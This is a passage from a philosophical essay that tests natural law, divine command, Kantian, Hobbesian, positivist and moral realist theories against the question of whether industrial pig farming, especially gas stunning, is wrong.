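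Later thinkers in the tradition disagreed about how far to take this. *Rights of and over animals in the ius naturae et gentium* describes the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, who held that killing an animal wrongs it no more than snapping a twig wrongs a tree. Other scholastics were uneasy with this view and said animals had a right to whatever their kind needs to flourish.

The Jesuit Post's *The Right to Life of Animals* (2026) objects to the idea of indirect duties. Poking a puppy with a nail would be abhorrent, but nobody calls it cruel to do the same to an oak tree. Cruelty can harm the character of the person who commits it only because the animal feels it. Aquinas could accept this and still deny that the puppy has a claim on anyone, since an act can reveal a bad character without wronging its victim. But if an animal's pain gives nobody a reason to stop, it is hard to explain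 why indifference to that pain is a bad trait.

Treating duties concerning animals as indirect duties to people also has odd implications for slaughter. Gas stunning requires less rough handling by staff than electrical stunning. If hurting pigs were wrong only because of its effects on people, this would be a reason to prefer gas. Yet the British government's advisers want to phase out gas because it harms the pigs.

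A natural law theorist can object to industrial farming on other grounds. Christopher Tollefsen argues in Public Discourse that whatever is wrong with factory farming is not an injustice to the animals. He sees a farm as an extension of the household, which ought to express the character of the people who live there, and he says that good people do not want to surround themselves with filth and casual violence. He has helped to kill and eat pigs on a friend's farm, where the family treats the animals well and says a prayer before slaughter, but he doubts that the worst factory farms could express anyone's good character. Because he sees no injustice in factory farming, he thinks that families may still buy the meat.

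Tollefsen was responding to the theologian Charles Camosy, who believes that animals can be victims of injustice. Tollefsen argues that if animals had the same moral status as people, it would be wrong to drive a car, build a city or plough a field, because all of these kill too many animals. This is a good argument against equal status, but a critic of farming needs to claim only that a pig's suffering counts for enough to outweigh cheaper pork. In his reply in Public Discourse (2014), Camosy welcomes Tollefsen's concession that something is wrong, and describes chickens that producers have altered so that they never feel full.

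Some writers also apply natural law to animals' own natures. First Things' *The Grammar of Animals* quotes an argument that every creature has a nature that defines its fulfilment, and that it is wrong to frustrate that nature. Confining a sow so that she cannot turn around is an obvious case. Aristotelian natural law theorists already accept that what is good for a dog depends on what dogs are, so the argument is a natural extension of their view. They would still need to explain why an animal's good gives people a duty.

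On any of these versions, if the critic and the defender disagree about whether industrial farming is wrong, at least one of them has misunderstood what is good for human beings or how they should respond to it. Aquinas thought a whole people could make this kind of mistake. He cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans saw nothing wrong with theft, and says that passion, bad habits or a bad natural disposition can distort people's reasoning. The critic could say that habit has distorted how the British think about pigs, while the defender could blame the critic's view on sentiment. To choose between them, we need an independent way to tell whose reasoning has gone wrong.

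An inclination is not enough to show that its object is good, still less that every way of obtaining it is acceptable. People are strongly drawn to power and prestige, for example, but natural law theorists usually leave these off their lists of goods. A defender of eating meat therefore can't rely only on the fact that people have always wanted to eat it.

### Divine command

Aquinas believed that God had reasons for the natural law and that people could discover many of them. Divine command theorists hold instead that acts are wrong because God forbids them. Robert Adams developed the most influential modern version of this theory.

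In 1973 Adams proposed that "wrong" means "contrary to God's commands" when certain Jews and Christians use it. This made it hard to see how a believer and an atheist could disagree about whether something was wrong, since they would mean different things by the word. In *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again* (1979), Adams gives up the claim about meaning and compares wrongness with water. People who talked about water were talking about H₂O long before anyone knew that water was H₂O. Similarly, people can all be talking about wrongness without knowing what it is.

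According to Adams, they do know the role that wrongness plays. It should be a property that acts have whether or not we think they do, and it should belong to most of the acts that we are surest are wrong, such as torturing children for fun. It should help to explain how we came to think those acts wrong and give us a reason to oppose them. If possible, it should also have more authority than any human institution. Adams argues that, for someone with typical Christian beliefs, the property that best fits this role is being contrary to the commands of a loving God. If there is no loving God, wrongness is whatever property fits the role next best, so the word still refers to something when atheists use it.

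The usual objection comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro says that the holy is what all the gods love, and Socrates asks whether they love it because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Applied to the commands of one God, the argument runs:

1. Either God has reasons for commanding some acts and forbidding others, or God has none.
2. If God has none, the commands are arbitrary, and cruelty would have been obligatory if God had commanded it.
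3. If God has reasons, those reasons already make the acts right or wrong, and the commands add nothing.
4. So either morality is arbitrary or it does not depend on God's commands.

Adams addresses the possibility of God commanding cruelty by making God's love part of the theory. A command to be cruel for cruelty's sake would not be the command of a loving God, so it would not be wrong to disobey it.

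Adams answers the other half by limiting the theory to obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) explains that he thinks an act can be kind or good before God commands anything, but an obligation exists only when someone makes a demand. This blocks the third premise, because God can forbid cruelty for being bad and the command still adds something by making cruelty wrong as well.

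Goodness, love and cruelty now need an explanation that does not depend on God's commands, and Adams explains goodness as likeness to God. The critic can therefore call the gas cruel to pigs, and so bad, without first finding a command against it, though she still needs a command to call using it wrong.

God's command is hard to find. Adams says that God must have revealed it, and lists several theories of how: the text of the Bible, the teaching of the Catholic Church, the Quakers' "inner light", and the moral feelings of believers and unbelievers alike. These theories could lead to different conclusions about farming. In Genesis, God first gives humans plants to eat and permits meat only after the flood. Aquinas cites both passages in favour of eating animals. The Catholic Catechism (reproduced by Beliefnet, 2024) says it is contrary to human dignity to make animals suffer or die needlessly,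 but does not say what counts as a need. The theologian Andrew Linzey holds that animals do not belong to us by right. *Animal theology and ethical concerns* (Wade, 2004) reports his conclusion that justice to them will require dismantling factory farming.

On Adams's theory, the critic and the defender disagree about what a loving God has commanded. A society's approval of pig farming cannot make the defender right. If God also speaks through moral feelings, the distress many people feel when they learn about the gas is some evidence for the critic, though the defender can point to the many believers who eat pork with a clear conscience.

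### The law of reason

Immanuel Kant thought that the moral law comes from reason itself. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he judges an action by its maxim, the principle on which the person acts. The universal law formula requires people to act only on maxims that they could also will everyone to follow. The humanity formula requires them to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means roughly the capacity to set goals and choose for reasons.

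Kant's example of a bad maxim is a false promise. Suppose a pig farmer who needs a loan promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and nobody could get a loan by making one. The farmer's plan works only if other people do not follow his maxim, so he cannot consistently will that everyone follow it. He also uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot agree to a deception while being deceived by it. An honest borrower uses the lender too, but in a way the lender can agree to.

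The same farmer's maxim of gassing pigs because it is the cheapest method has neither problem. Every farmer could act on it at the same time, and in Britain most of the industry does. The humanity formula does not protect the pigs, since they lack humanity in Kant's sense. Rowlands, unlike Kant, asks whether the farmer would accept the practice if he might turn out to be a pig.

Kant therefore reached much the same conclusion as Aquinas. In a passage that Levine quotes in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, Kant said that a man who shoots a dog too old to work does not fail in any duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge. But Kant thought that the man damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. He also thought that we should kill animals painlessly where we can. The critic could use this against carbon dioxide stunning, but on Kant's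 view she would be wrong to say that anyone owed the pig a better death.

Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, rejects this conclusion. Her argument in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) begins with what people do whenever they pursue something. A man with toothache goes to a dentist because the pain is bad for him. He also thinks his pain gives other people a reason to help, or at least not to get in his way. He is treating what is good or bad for him as important in its own right, and Korsgaard argues that this makes sense only if he regards himself as an end in himself.

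She then asks what feature of himself he is treating as an end. Kant's answer was his capacity for rational choice. But a toothache is bad for the man because he is a creature for whom things can go well or badly, not because he can reason, and a pig is such a creature too. If he counts his own good as important on this basis, it would be arbitrary to deny that the pig's good is important. As Sebo (2019) summarizes the argument, anyone who values anything must value all sentient beings as ends.

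Kantians have traditionally objected that obligations hold only among beings who can make and follow moral laws together. Korsgaard answers that only rational beings can make moral laws, but the laws they make can protect others, just as a parliament can protect children who have no vote. This answer seems right, but it shows only that pigs could have Kantian claims. Whether they actually have them depends on the argument about toothache.

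That argument is easier to resist. An egoist could say that his toothache matters to him, that the pig's pain matters to the pig, and that neither fact gives anyone else a reason. Korsgaard can reply that hardly anyone lives like this, since people resent those who hurt them and expect others to see why. The defender of farming also expects others to take his pain seriously, so he has to explain why the same kind of pain matters less in a pig. On Korsgaard's view he has no good explanation, so he is being inconsistent. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) acknowledges that she thinks animals' moral claims are much more extensive than most people do.

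### The law of the state

Thomas Hobbes is the philosopher most often associated with the idea that there is no justice without a state. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people without a government would live in a condition of war, because nothing would make them keep their agreements. He defines injustice as breaking a covenant, a binding agreement about future conduct. If nobody can enforce covenants, people cannot safely rely on them, so the covenants do not bind and breaking them is not unjust.

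Hobbes believed in laws of nature, such as the law that people should seek peace, so he did not equate morality with the state's commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as a natural law theorist for believing in such laws. He also allowed that a ruler could act wickedly, though not unjustly towards the subjects who had authorized that rule. But his laws of nature are directions for staying alive among people who could kill us. He condemned cruelty, for instance, because hurting people without reason leads to war.

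Hobbes says that we cannot make covenants with beasts, because they do not understand our speech and so can neither accept a right nor give one up. On his view, a farmer therefore does no injustice to pigs. If Parliament banned the gas, a farmer who kept using it would act unjustly, but only towards other people. Until then, Hobbes would say that the defender breaks no law and that the critic is wrong to call the farm unjust, though she can campaign for a ban.

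Legal positivists make a more modest claim, which is about law rather than morality. They hold that whether a law exists depends on social facts and not on its merits. According to John Gardner, even an appalling norm is a valid law if the relevant people have announced, practised, enforced or similarly engaged with it, while an excellent norm that nobody has ever engaged with is not a law.

Early positivists thought of laws as a sovereign's commands, backed by threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* describes several problems with this view, including that a cooperative community could have laws that everyone obeyed voluntarily. H. L. A. Hart proposed instead that every legal system rests on a rule by which officials recognize other rules as law. In Britain, for example, officials treat Acts of Parliament as law. This rule exists because officials follow it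 and expect one another to, so it is much like the social norms Bicchieri describes.

Legal positivists can say that gassing pigs is legal in Britain, but their positivism does not commit them to a view about whether it is right. Natural law theorists see a closer connection between law and justice. Aquinas called a human law that conflicts with natural law a perversion of law. But he would not have inferred that a practice is acceptable just because a state permits it.

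People often infer that a practice is morally acceptable because it is legal, and slavery shows why this is a mistake. In 1781 the crew of the British slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captive Africans into the sea, and the ship's owners claimed on their insurance for lost cargo. A jury found in the owners' favour. When the insurers challenged the verdict in 1783, Lord Mansfield, the presiding judge, said that in law the case was the same as if horses had gone overboard. The court ordered a new trial, but nobody was prosecuted for murder. Trading in human beings and insuring them as property remained legal for decades, and almost everyone now condemns both.

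Someone who defends pig farming on the grounds that it is legal must assume that the law permits only acceptable things. Slavery was once legal, so it is a counterexample to that assumption. It does not show that pig farming is wrong, since most legal practices are harmless. A conventionalist could reply that slavery was acceptable by the standards of its time, but would then be relying on those standards rather than on the law.

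The defender could make the weaker claim that legality is some evidence of acceptability, because legislators have usually considered the objections. This is reasonable in general, but it gives little support to carbon dioxide stunning, which the government's own advisers oppose. Laws also differ from place to place. California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of some pork that is legal in other states, and it would be strange if the same pork were morally acceptable in one state but not in another. Whether passing such a law changes people's moral opinions is a separate, empirical question.

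### Norms or objective values

State law belongs with social norms, since it exists only because people make, recognize and enforce it. Hobbes's laws of nature are harder to classify. No society can change them, but they depend on what people want, because Hobbes thought things are good only insofar as people desire them. He could treat these laws as universal because he believed every healthy person wants most to avoid a violent death.

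In Aquinas's natural law theory, moral values are objective. What is good for human beings depends on their nature, not on their opinions or agreements. The same is true in versions that leave God out, such as Philippa Foot's in *Natural Goodness* (2001).

Divine command theory has features of both the social and the objective views of morality. Adams calls wrongness objective because acts have it whatever we think of them. But in *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, Adams (1987) also describes the view as a social theory of obligation, with God as the most important participant in our system of relationships. If God counts as a person, obligations on this theory are not strictly stance-independent, because they depend on God's stance. They are still independent of every human stance, which is what matters to a reformer whose whole society disagrees with her.

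Kantians tend to reject the choice between social norms and objective facts. On their view, rational beings give the moral law to themselves rather than discovering it as a fact outside themselves. But they could not have given themselves a different law, because its content follows from what it is to act for reasons. Korsgaard makes a similar claim about value in *Fellow Creatures*, where she says that "all importance is tethered", meaning that nothing can matter without mattering to someone. On her view, a pig's suffering matters to the pig, and anyone who makes claims on behalf of their own good has to take it into account, even in a society with no norm against causing it.

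This Kantian view is still stance-dependent by Cuneo's definition, because it derives moral truth from what valuing commits us to. That gives conventionalists little support, since a Kantian thinks that every society on Earth could be wrong about pigs. Realists ask why anyone ought to be consistent in what they value, and suspect that the answer must be a moral or rational truth that does not depend on anyone's valuing.

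## Morality as objective fact

Moral realists agree that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, but they disagree about what kind of fact makes these claims true. Naturalists think that observation and science can investigate moral facts, as they can facts about health. Non-naturalists think that moral facts are a distinct kind of fact, and that no scientific discovery could establish one without a moral premise.

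### Why morality looks objective

Both groups can appeal to how people ordinarily think about right and wrong. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch offers three tests. The first comes from a joke about a child who is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach is that he dislikes it. A similar remark isn't funny when a man says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong.

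The second test is to consider what it feels like to argue about a question. Enoch thinks that arguing about abortion feels like arguing about the causes of global warming, not like arguing about which chocolate is nicer. The third is to consider what would be true if everyone thought differently. Top hats would be in fashion if we all wore them and thought they were cool, but smoking would cause cancer even if we all thought it harmless. Enoch expects most people to say that sex discrimination would still be wrong in a society where everyone approved of it.

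The critic of industrial farming probably passes these tests, since she is likely to be glad that nobody raised her to ignore what happens to pigs. The defender may pass them too, because he could be glad that he was not raised to believe that eating pigs is murder, a view he thinks is wrong. Enoch accepts that the tests show only that people aim to state objective truths when they talk about morality. Many religious claims would also pass, and they cannot all be true. Enoch still regards the appearance of objectivity as a good reason to believe in it until someone produces a stronger argument against it.

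### Moral facts as natural facts

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) says he thinks goodness is the same kind of property as health. A healthy body has many features that tend to occur together because each helps to maintain the others, though some people are neither clearly healthy nor clearly ill. Doctors learned what these features are by studying bodies, not by analysing the word "health".

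Boyd thinks moral goodness has the same structure. People need food and medical care, but also love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and recreation. When they enjoy these goods in moderation, each makes the others easier to obtain. Mutual respect, education and democracy help hold the cluster together. For Boyd, moral goodness is this cluster and whatever sustains it, and an action is good to the extent that it promotes either.

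If this is right, people learn about goodness by observing human life, and political changes serve as experiments. Boyd suggests that people could see the full peculiarity of slavery only after the first limited democracies had taught them more about human needs. A society could be wrong about goodness much as it can be wrong about nutrition.

All the goods on Boyd's list are human. If goodness were exactly this cluster, gassing pigs would be bad only insofar as it harmed humans, which is close to what Aquinas and Kant believed. But Boyd offers his list as an example and expects other lists to fit the same framework, so a naturalist could add the needs of animals. Explaining what would make the longer list correct is harder. A pig's health, comfort and company also support one another, but they do little to support human friendship or democracy.

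*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) begins with what is good for a single person. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full information and perfect reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so these are good for Lonnie whether or not he wants them. Another traveller in the same condition, Tad, does want clear fluids, and he recovers while Lonnie stays listless. We can explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants matched his interests.

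Railton holds that Lonnie-Plus only detects Lonnie's interests, though his theory may seem to make value depend on a hypothetical person's attitudes, which Cuneo would count as stances. Facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make it true that he needs clear fluids, and they also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them.

Railton gets from a person's good to morality by asking what it would be rational to approve of if we had full information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. An action is right to the extent that it meets this standard. He thinks societies can gradually learn to meet it, because groups whose interests a society neglects tend to become discontented and may rebel.

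Facts about a pig's lungs and nerves could give it an interest in avoiding carbon dioxide, just as facts about Lonnie's body give him an interest in clear fluids, even though a pig could not become a fully informed adviser and still be a pig. If "everyone affected" includes pigs, Railton's standard would count strongly against industrial farming. But Railton says he is discussing human value, so the critic would have to argue for this extension. She also could not expect societies to learn about pigs' interests in the way he describes, because pigs do not rebel.

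### Whether moral facts explain anything

Harman argues that we do not need moral facts to explain anything, including our own moral beliefs. In his best-known example, retold in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), someone sees hoodlums burning a cat and thinks "that's wrong". To explain this thought, we need only say that the person already believed that cruelty to animals is wrong. By contrast, when a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, the best explanation of the trail is that a proton went through.

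Nicholas Sturgeon replied by asking what would have happened if the moral facts had been different. Teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) list several of his examples. Hitler would not have ordered the Holocaust if he had been a decent man. If the hoodlums had not been treating the cat wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking it, and we would not have thought they were treating it wrongly. Moral facts therefore seem to affect what people do and believe.

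Harman can answer that the cat's pain is enough for this explanation and that the wrongness of causing it adds nothing. Sturgeon's reply is most convincing if wrongness consists in facts like the cat's pain, as a naturalist may believe. Sturgeon also assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, so his reply shows that such facts could explain things, not that they exist.

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, describes another reply, which non-naturalists can give. They can argue that we use moral thought to work out what ought to happen, not to explain what does happen. If so, testing moral facts by their usefulness in explanations is a mistake.

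### Whether naturalism would approve of terrible moral codes

Some naturalists identify moral facts by asking what morality does for people. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser think that moral beliefs evolved partly to support cooperation. In their view, moral truths are the rules in a near-optimal set, one that would produce large, stable gains from cooperation and distribute them appropriately. Critics object that slavery, honour killing and foot-binding have existed in societies whose members cooperated well, so by this method, those practices might be right.

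*Naturalizing Moral Naturalism* (Isserow, 2023) argues that a rule can last for centuries without being close to the best available. Foot-binding began as a way for rich families to show that they could afford to immobilize a potential worker. Once everyone did it, the practice no longer showed wealth and everyone was worse off, but a family that stopped on its own would have ruined its daughter's chances of marriage. Harmful rules also last because people punish those who break them and because the powerful spread beliefs that justify their position.

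Isserow adds that rules are unlikely to be near-optimal if they heavily discount the interests of a large part of the population. The people who lose out resent such rules, and keeping them enforced takes a lot of resources. Women in Saudi Arabia, for example, protested against the ban on women driving by driving a convoy through Riyadh.

This answer is reasonable when the oppressed group is large, although Isserow acknowledges that a full defence would have to examine moral codes case by case. It is weaker for groups small enough to suppress easily, and it does not seem to work for pigs, which do not resist collectively and which farmers confine to save money. People could keep cooperating very successfully under rules that permitted industrial farming. A naturalist who still thinks such farming is wrong would need a different account of what morality is for, one that gives animals' interests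 weight from the start.

### The open question argument

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that every form of naturalism is mistaken. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his target was the attempt to define moral words in natural terms, for instance by defining "good" as "pleasant". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If "good" meant "pleasant", anyone who wondered whether something pleasant was good would be confused, like someone who wondered whether a triangle had three sides.
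2. A person can wonder whether something pleasant is good without being confused.
3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
4. The same reasoning works for any other natural term.
5. So goodness is not a natural property.

Moore's argument applies to definitions of "right" such as "conforms to the rules in force in our society". The critic of farming can admit that pig farming conforms to her society's rules and still sensibly ask whether it is right. If Moore's argument succeeds, it counts against conventionalists who offer their view as a definition of moral words.

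Most philosophers now think the last step fails. Adams's comparison with water shows why. People could once wonder whether water was H₂O without being confused, even though it was. Two concepts can therefore differ even when they pick out the same thing. Goodness might likewise be a natural property even though we couldn't learn this from the definition of "good". Conventionalists can also use this reply and say that wrongness has turned out to be the violation of a society's norms.

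Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object that moral words do not behave like "water". Suppose people on another planet use "water" for a liquid that looks the same but is chemically different. We would say their word means something else. Now suppose they use "right" to guide their conduct, as we do, but a different natural property regulates how they use it. If "right" worked like "water", they would be talking about something else. Yet it seems we could disagree with them about what is right. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, which defends naturalism, reports that many philosophers think this objection is fatal to any version of naturalism it affects.

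Timothy Williamson discusses a similar case in *Good as Usual* (2025). According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), he asks why the two groups could not both be stating mind-independent truths about different properties. This would keep moral facts objective, but it would not settle which of the two properties to care about. A society whose word "good" tracked only human welfare could be right about what is good in its own sense and not care about what is good in the critic's sense, which also covers the welfare of pigs.

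### Enoch's two arguments

Moore concluded that goodness is a non-natural property. Philosophers long regarded this view as dead, but it has revived in the past few decades, often under the name "robust realism". *Robustness in Moral Reality* (Ingram, 2016) explains that robust realists think moral facts are not reducible to descriptive ones, are beyond the reach of the sciences, do not depend on any actual or hypothetical attitudes, and have authority over people regardless of what they want.

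Enoch gives two main arguments for this view in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). One, which he also presents in *How Objectivity Matters*, concerns how people should treat conflicts of preference. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film. It would be wrong for either to insist. They should step back from their preferences and find an impartial solution, such as tossing a coin.

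Now suppose that the critic and the defender jointly own a slaughterhouse and disagree about whether to keep using carbon dioxide. If their disagreement were only a clash of preferences, they ought to toss a coin over this too. But the critic thinks she should refuse to give way, because the pigs will suffer if she loses the toss. Enoch concludes that theories that reduce morality to preferences or attitudes have unacceptable implications about what people ought to do.

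Subjectivists can reply that being impartial does not mean giving every preference the same weight. Perhaps a preference about a pig's suffering deserves more respect than a preference for tennis, even if both are only preferences. They would then have to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that suffering matters more than tennis. But subjectivists can say this too, as a way of expressing a further attitude. The argument therefore seems to challenge subjectivists without refuting them. It is less of a problem for conventionalists, who can treat many moral disputes as factual disputes about what a group's norms require.

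Enoch's other argument, in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, is that truths about what people ought to do are indispensable for deliberation, whereas electrons are indispensable for explaining what physicists observe. Someone deciding whether to give up pork is trying to discover what she has most reason to do, not just to predict what she will do or find out what she wants most. This makes sense only if there is an answer to discover. Enoch thinks that nobody can give up deliberating, and that we are therefore justified in believing in whatever deliberation requires.

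In *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, Worsnip rejects the analogy with explanation. One reason to doubt the analogy is that a belief may be unavoidable in deliberation and still be false. For example, people may be unable to deliberate without believing that they have free will, and they might not have it. In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Kelley tries to improve the argument by basing it on what successful inquiry requires. Even if some version works, it shows only that there are truths about what people have reason to do, not whether any of them concern the treatment of pigs.

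Other non-naturalists describe moral facts differently. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), held that there are irreducible truths about what people have reason to do, but that these truths do not require any strange objects or properties to exist in the way stars do. Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Moral Realism* (2003), held that natural facts make up each instance of wrongness, although wrongness is not the same thing as any natural property.

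### Queerness

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the error theorist J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective values, because they would have to be "queer", or utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Knowing that something was good would be enough to make a person want to pursue it, whatever else they wanted. We would also need a special faculty to detect such values. And there would have to be some connection between an act's cruelty and its wrongness, which Mackie found mysterious.

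The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a realist reply to Mackie based on pain. If someone claims to believe that an experience will hurt but has no inclination to avoid it, we suspect that they are insincere or do not understand what they are saying. Beliefs about one's own future pain therefore seem to have the same connection with motivation that Mackie found strange, yet nobody doubts that pain exists.

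This reply shows that a fact can be real even if believing in it tends to motivate people. But pain motivates the one who feels it. Mackie could easily accept that a pig's pain motivates the pig to struggle, while denying that it gives a farmer who doesn't care a reason to stop. The example of pain does not show that such reasons exist.

Many naturalists agree with Mackie that no moral facts give people reasons to act regardless of what they want, but they do not think that morality needs such facts. Railton describes a knave who admits that his conduct is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" The knave understands what injustice is but may have no reason to avoid it. Isserow argues that most human beings do have such reasons, because caring about how we treat one another is a deep and stable part of human psychology. Most people's concern for pigs seems less deep and less stable, so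 this argument may not extend to how we treat them.

Non-naturalists usually defend reasons that apply to everyone, often by pointing to reasons for belief. If the evidence shows that pigs feel pain, a farmer ought to believe that they do, even if he would rather not. Mackie presumably thought his readers ought to accept his arguments, whatever they wanted to believe. If reasons for belief can apply to people regardless of their desires, it is less strange that moral reasons can too. An error theorist could reject both kinds of reason, but would then find it hard to say that anyone ought to accept error theory.

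### From suffering to farming

The best-known argument against industrial farming comes from Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer then shared R. M. Hare's view that moral judgements prescribe conduct for everyone and do not report facts. He later changed his mind, and *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), written with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, defends objective moral truths.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer build on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He thought that careful reflection reveals a few self-evident moral principles. One is that, from the point of view of the universe, any one individual's good is no more important than any other's. Another is that a rational being ought to aim at good in general and not only at some part of it. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasures and pains of animals. Combining his principles with Singer's original argument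 gives something like this:

1. Suffering is bad in itself, whatever anyone thinks of it, and this includes the suffering of animals.
2. The same amount of suffering is equally bad whoever experiences it.
3. It is wrong to cause great suffering for the sake of benefits that do not outweigh it.
4. Industrial farming causes animals great suffering.
5. The benefits of industrial farming do not outweigh this suffering.
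6. So industrial farming is wrong.

The first premise is the realist one. In *The Worth of Moral Worth*, written for a meeting of the Aristotelian Society in November 2026, Ayars treats the badness of suffering as a feature of reality and argues that it can affect what happens through someone's will. If a slaughterhouse stops using gas because the price has risen, the pigs' suffering has played no part. If the owner stops using it because the suffering is bad, that badness is the owner's reason and so helps to prevent the suffering. Ayars thinks that a universe in which this happens is better than a purely mechanical one, even when the response achieves little. This account explains what it is to respond to the badness of suffering but assumes that suffering is bad, so persuading someone who doubts the first premise would take another argument.

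Realists are more likely to reject the second premise. Singer defends it by comparing a preference for one's own species with racism. Someone who says a pig's pain matters less because pigs cannot reason seems committed to saying the same about a newborn baby's pain. If they say it matters less simply because pigs are not human, they have to explain why species should count when race does not. Singer's principle applies to suffering and not to the value of lives. He allows that it may be worse to kill a being that has plans for its future, so his argument is stronger against the gas than against painless slaughter.

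But a realist can think it an objective fact that animals count for less. Shelly Kagan, who has also defended moral realism, argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that most animals have a lower moral status than people, so harms to them matter less. The size of this difference is important. Ayars estimates that pigs in American slaughterhouses suffer in the gas for a total of about seventy-four years each year. If a pig's pain had one hundredth of the weight of a human's, this would be equivalent to about nine months of human suffering. A defender might think that supplying pork to more than 300 million people justifies this, but he would also have to count the months each pig spends in confinement. Kagan himself thinks that people treat animals appallingly, even allowing for their lower status.

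Some moral realists go further and reject the third premise for animals. Finnis thinks morality is objective but that pigs cannot have goods in the full sense. On his view, making a pig suffer would not wrong it, even if its suffering far outweighed the benefits to people. The fifth premise is also disputable because it depends partly on how good the alternatives to industrial farming are and what they would cost. Realism alone therefore does not imply that industrial farming is wrong. Critics also need to show that animals' suffering has considerable weight, which a realist who defends industrial farming can consistently deny.

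### What follows for the critic and the defender

If realism is true, the critic who calls industrial farming a grave wrong and the defender who calls it acceptable cannot both be right. They may both be wrong, since it might be a minor wrong. Boyd would add that goodness, like health, may have borderline cases with no definite answer. But neither can become right just by persuading the other, or by moving to a country where more people agree with them.

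A whole society can also be mistaken. If all but one person in Britain approved of gassing pigs, a realist could still say that it was wrong and that the one objector was right. Conventionalists find it difficult to say this about reformers. But if the defender is right that pigs' pain hardly matters, a society that banned pig farming for the pigs' sake would also be mistaken, even if every citizen supported the ban.

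But realists have to explain how anyone could know who is right. This is easier for conventionalists, since people can learn a society's norms by living in it. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) accepts that realists need such an explanation. Scientists can find out how the gas affects a pig, but as Hume pointed out, no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from such facts without a moral premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that psychology has a similar gap, since no psychological conclusion follows from entirely non-psychological premises, yet psychologists know things. So the gap does not show that moral knowledge is impossible, but realists still have to explain where the moral premises come from.

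Naturalists such as Boyd say that we test moral beliefs the way scientists test theories, by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit each other and what we observe. Non-naturalists more often compare morality with mathematics, where people also gain knowledge without experiments. Shafer-Landau thinks that some moral principles are self-evident, for instance that it is wrong, other things being equal, to take pleasure in another's pain.

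These methods work best for claims that almost everyone already accepts. The critic and the defender can agree that pain is bad and still disagree about how much a pig's pain counts, which is neither self-evident nor measurable. They can check their answers against what they think about dogs and babies, and one of them may turn out to be inconsistent. But their starting judgements may have come from the people around them, so a realist needs some reason to think those judgements are roughly accurate.

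## The arguments from disagreement and from evolution

Realists have to explain why people's starting moral judgements should be roughly accurate. This is harder because people brought up in different places often start from different judgements, and where they start from the same ones, evolution may explain the agreement better than moral truth does. Philosophers have used both points to argue against realism.

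### The argument from relativity

Mackie, the error theorist who called objective values queer, also gave an "argument from relativity". It begins with the variation in moral codes between societies, between periods, and between classes within one society. Mackie accepted that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. But he thought that scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence, whereas people's moral views seem to follow from how they already live. Philosophers usually present this as an inference to the best explanation:

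1. People disagree widely and deeply about morality.
2. The best explanation is that their moral views reflect their ways of life, not that they are all perceiving objective values, most of them badly.
3. So their moral views probably do not reflect objective values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that the explanation in the second step is neutral about whether moral facts exist. People might approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and monogamy might also be good. So at most the argument shows that the variety of moral codes doesn't support realism. To turn it into an objection, Mackie's followers need to add that if there were moral facts, people would be able to discover them. A realist could deny this, but Enoch (2009), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, says that moral facts nobody could discover would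 be "a very small comfort".

### How realists explain disagreement

Enoch examines ten arguments from disagreement against realism and thinks Mackie's is one of the few with any force. But he also thinks realists can explain quite easily why people disagree about moral facts.

Some disputes about right and wrong come from disagreement about nonmoral facts. People who treat their dead differently may disagree only about what happens after death. People can also apply a shared principle in different circumstances, as Harman's English and French drivers do. Enoch doubts that these explanations cover every dispute. He finds it very unlikely that a Nazi would come to support human rights just by learning that Jews feel pain and humiliation as much as Aryans do. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Notre Dame, also criticizes realists who say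 that the two sides in such disputes share the same values.

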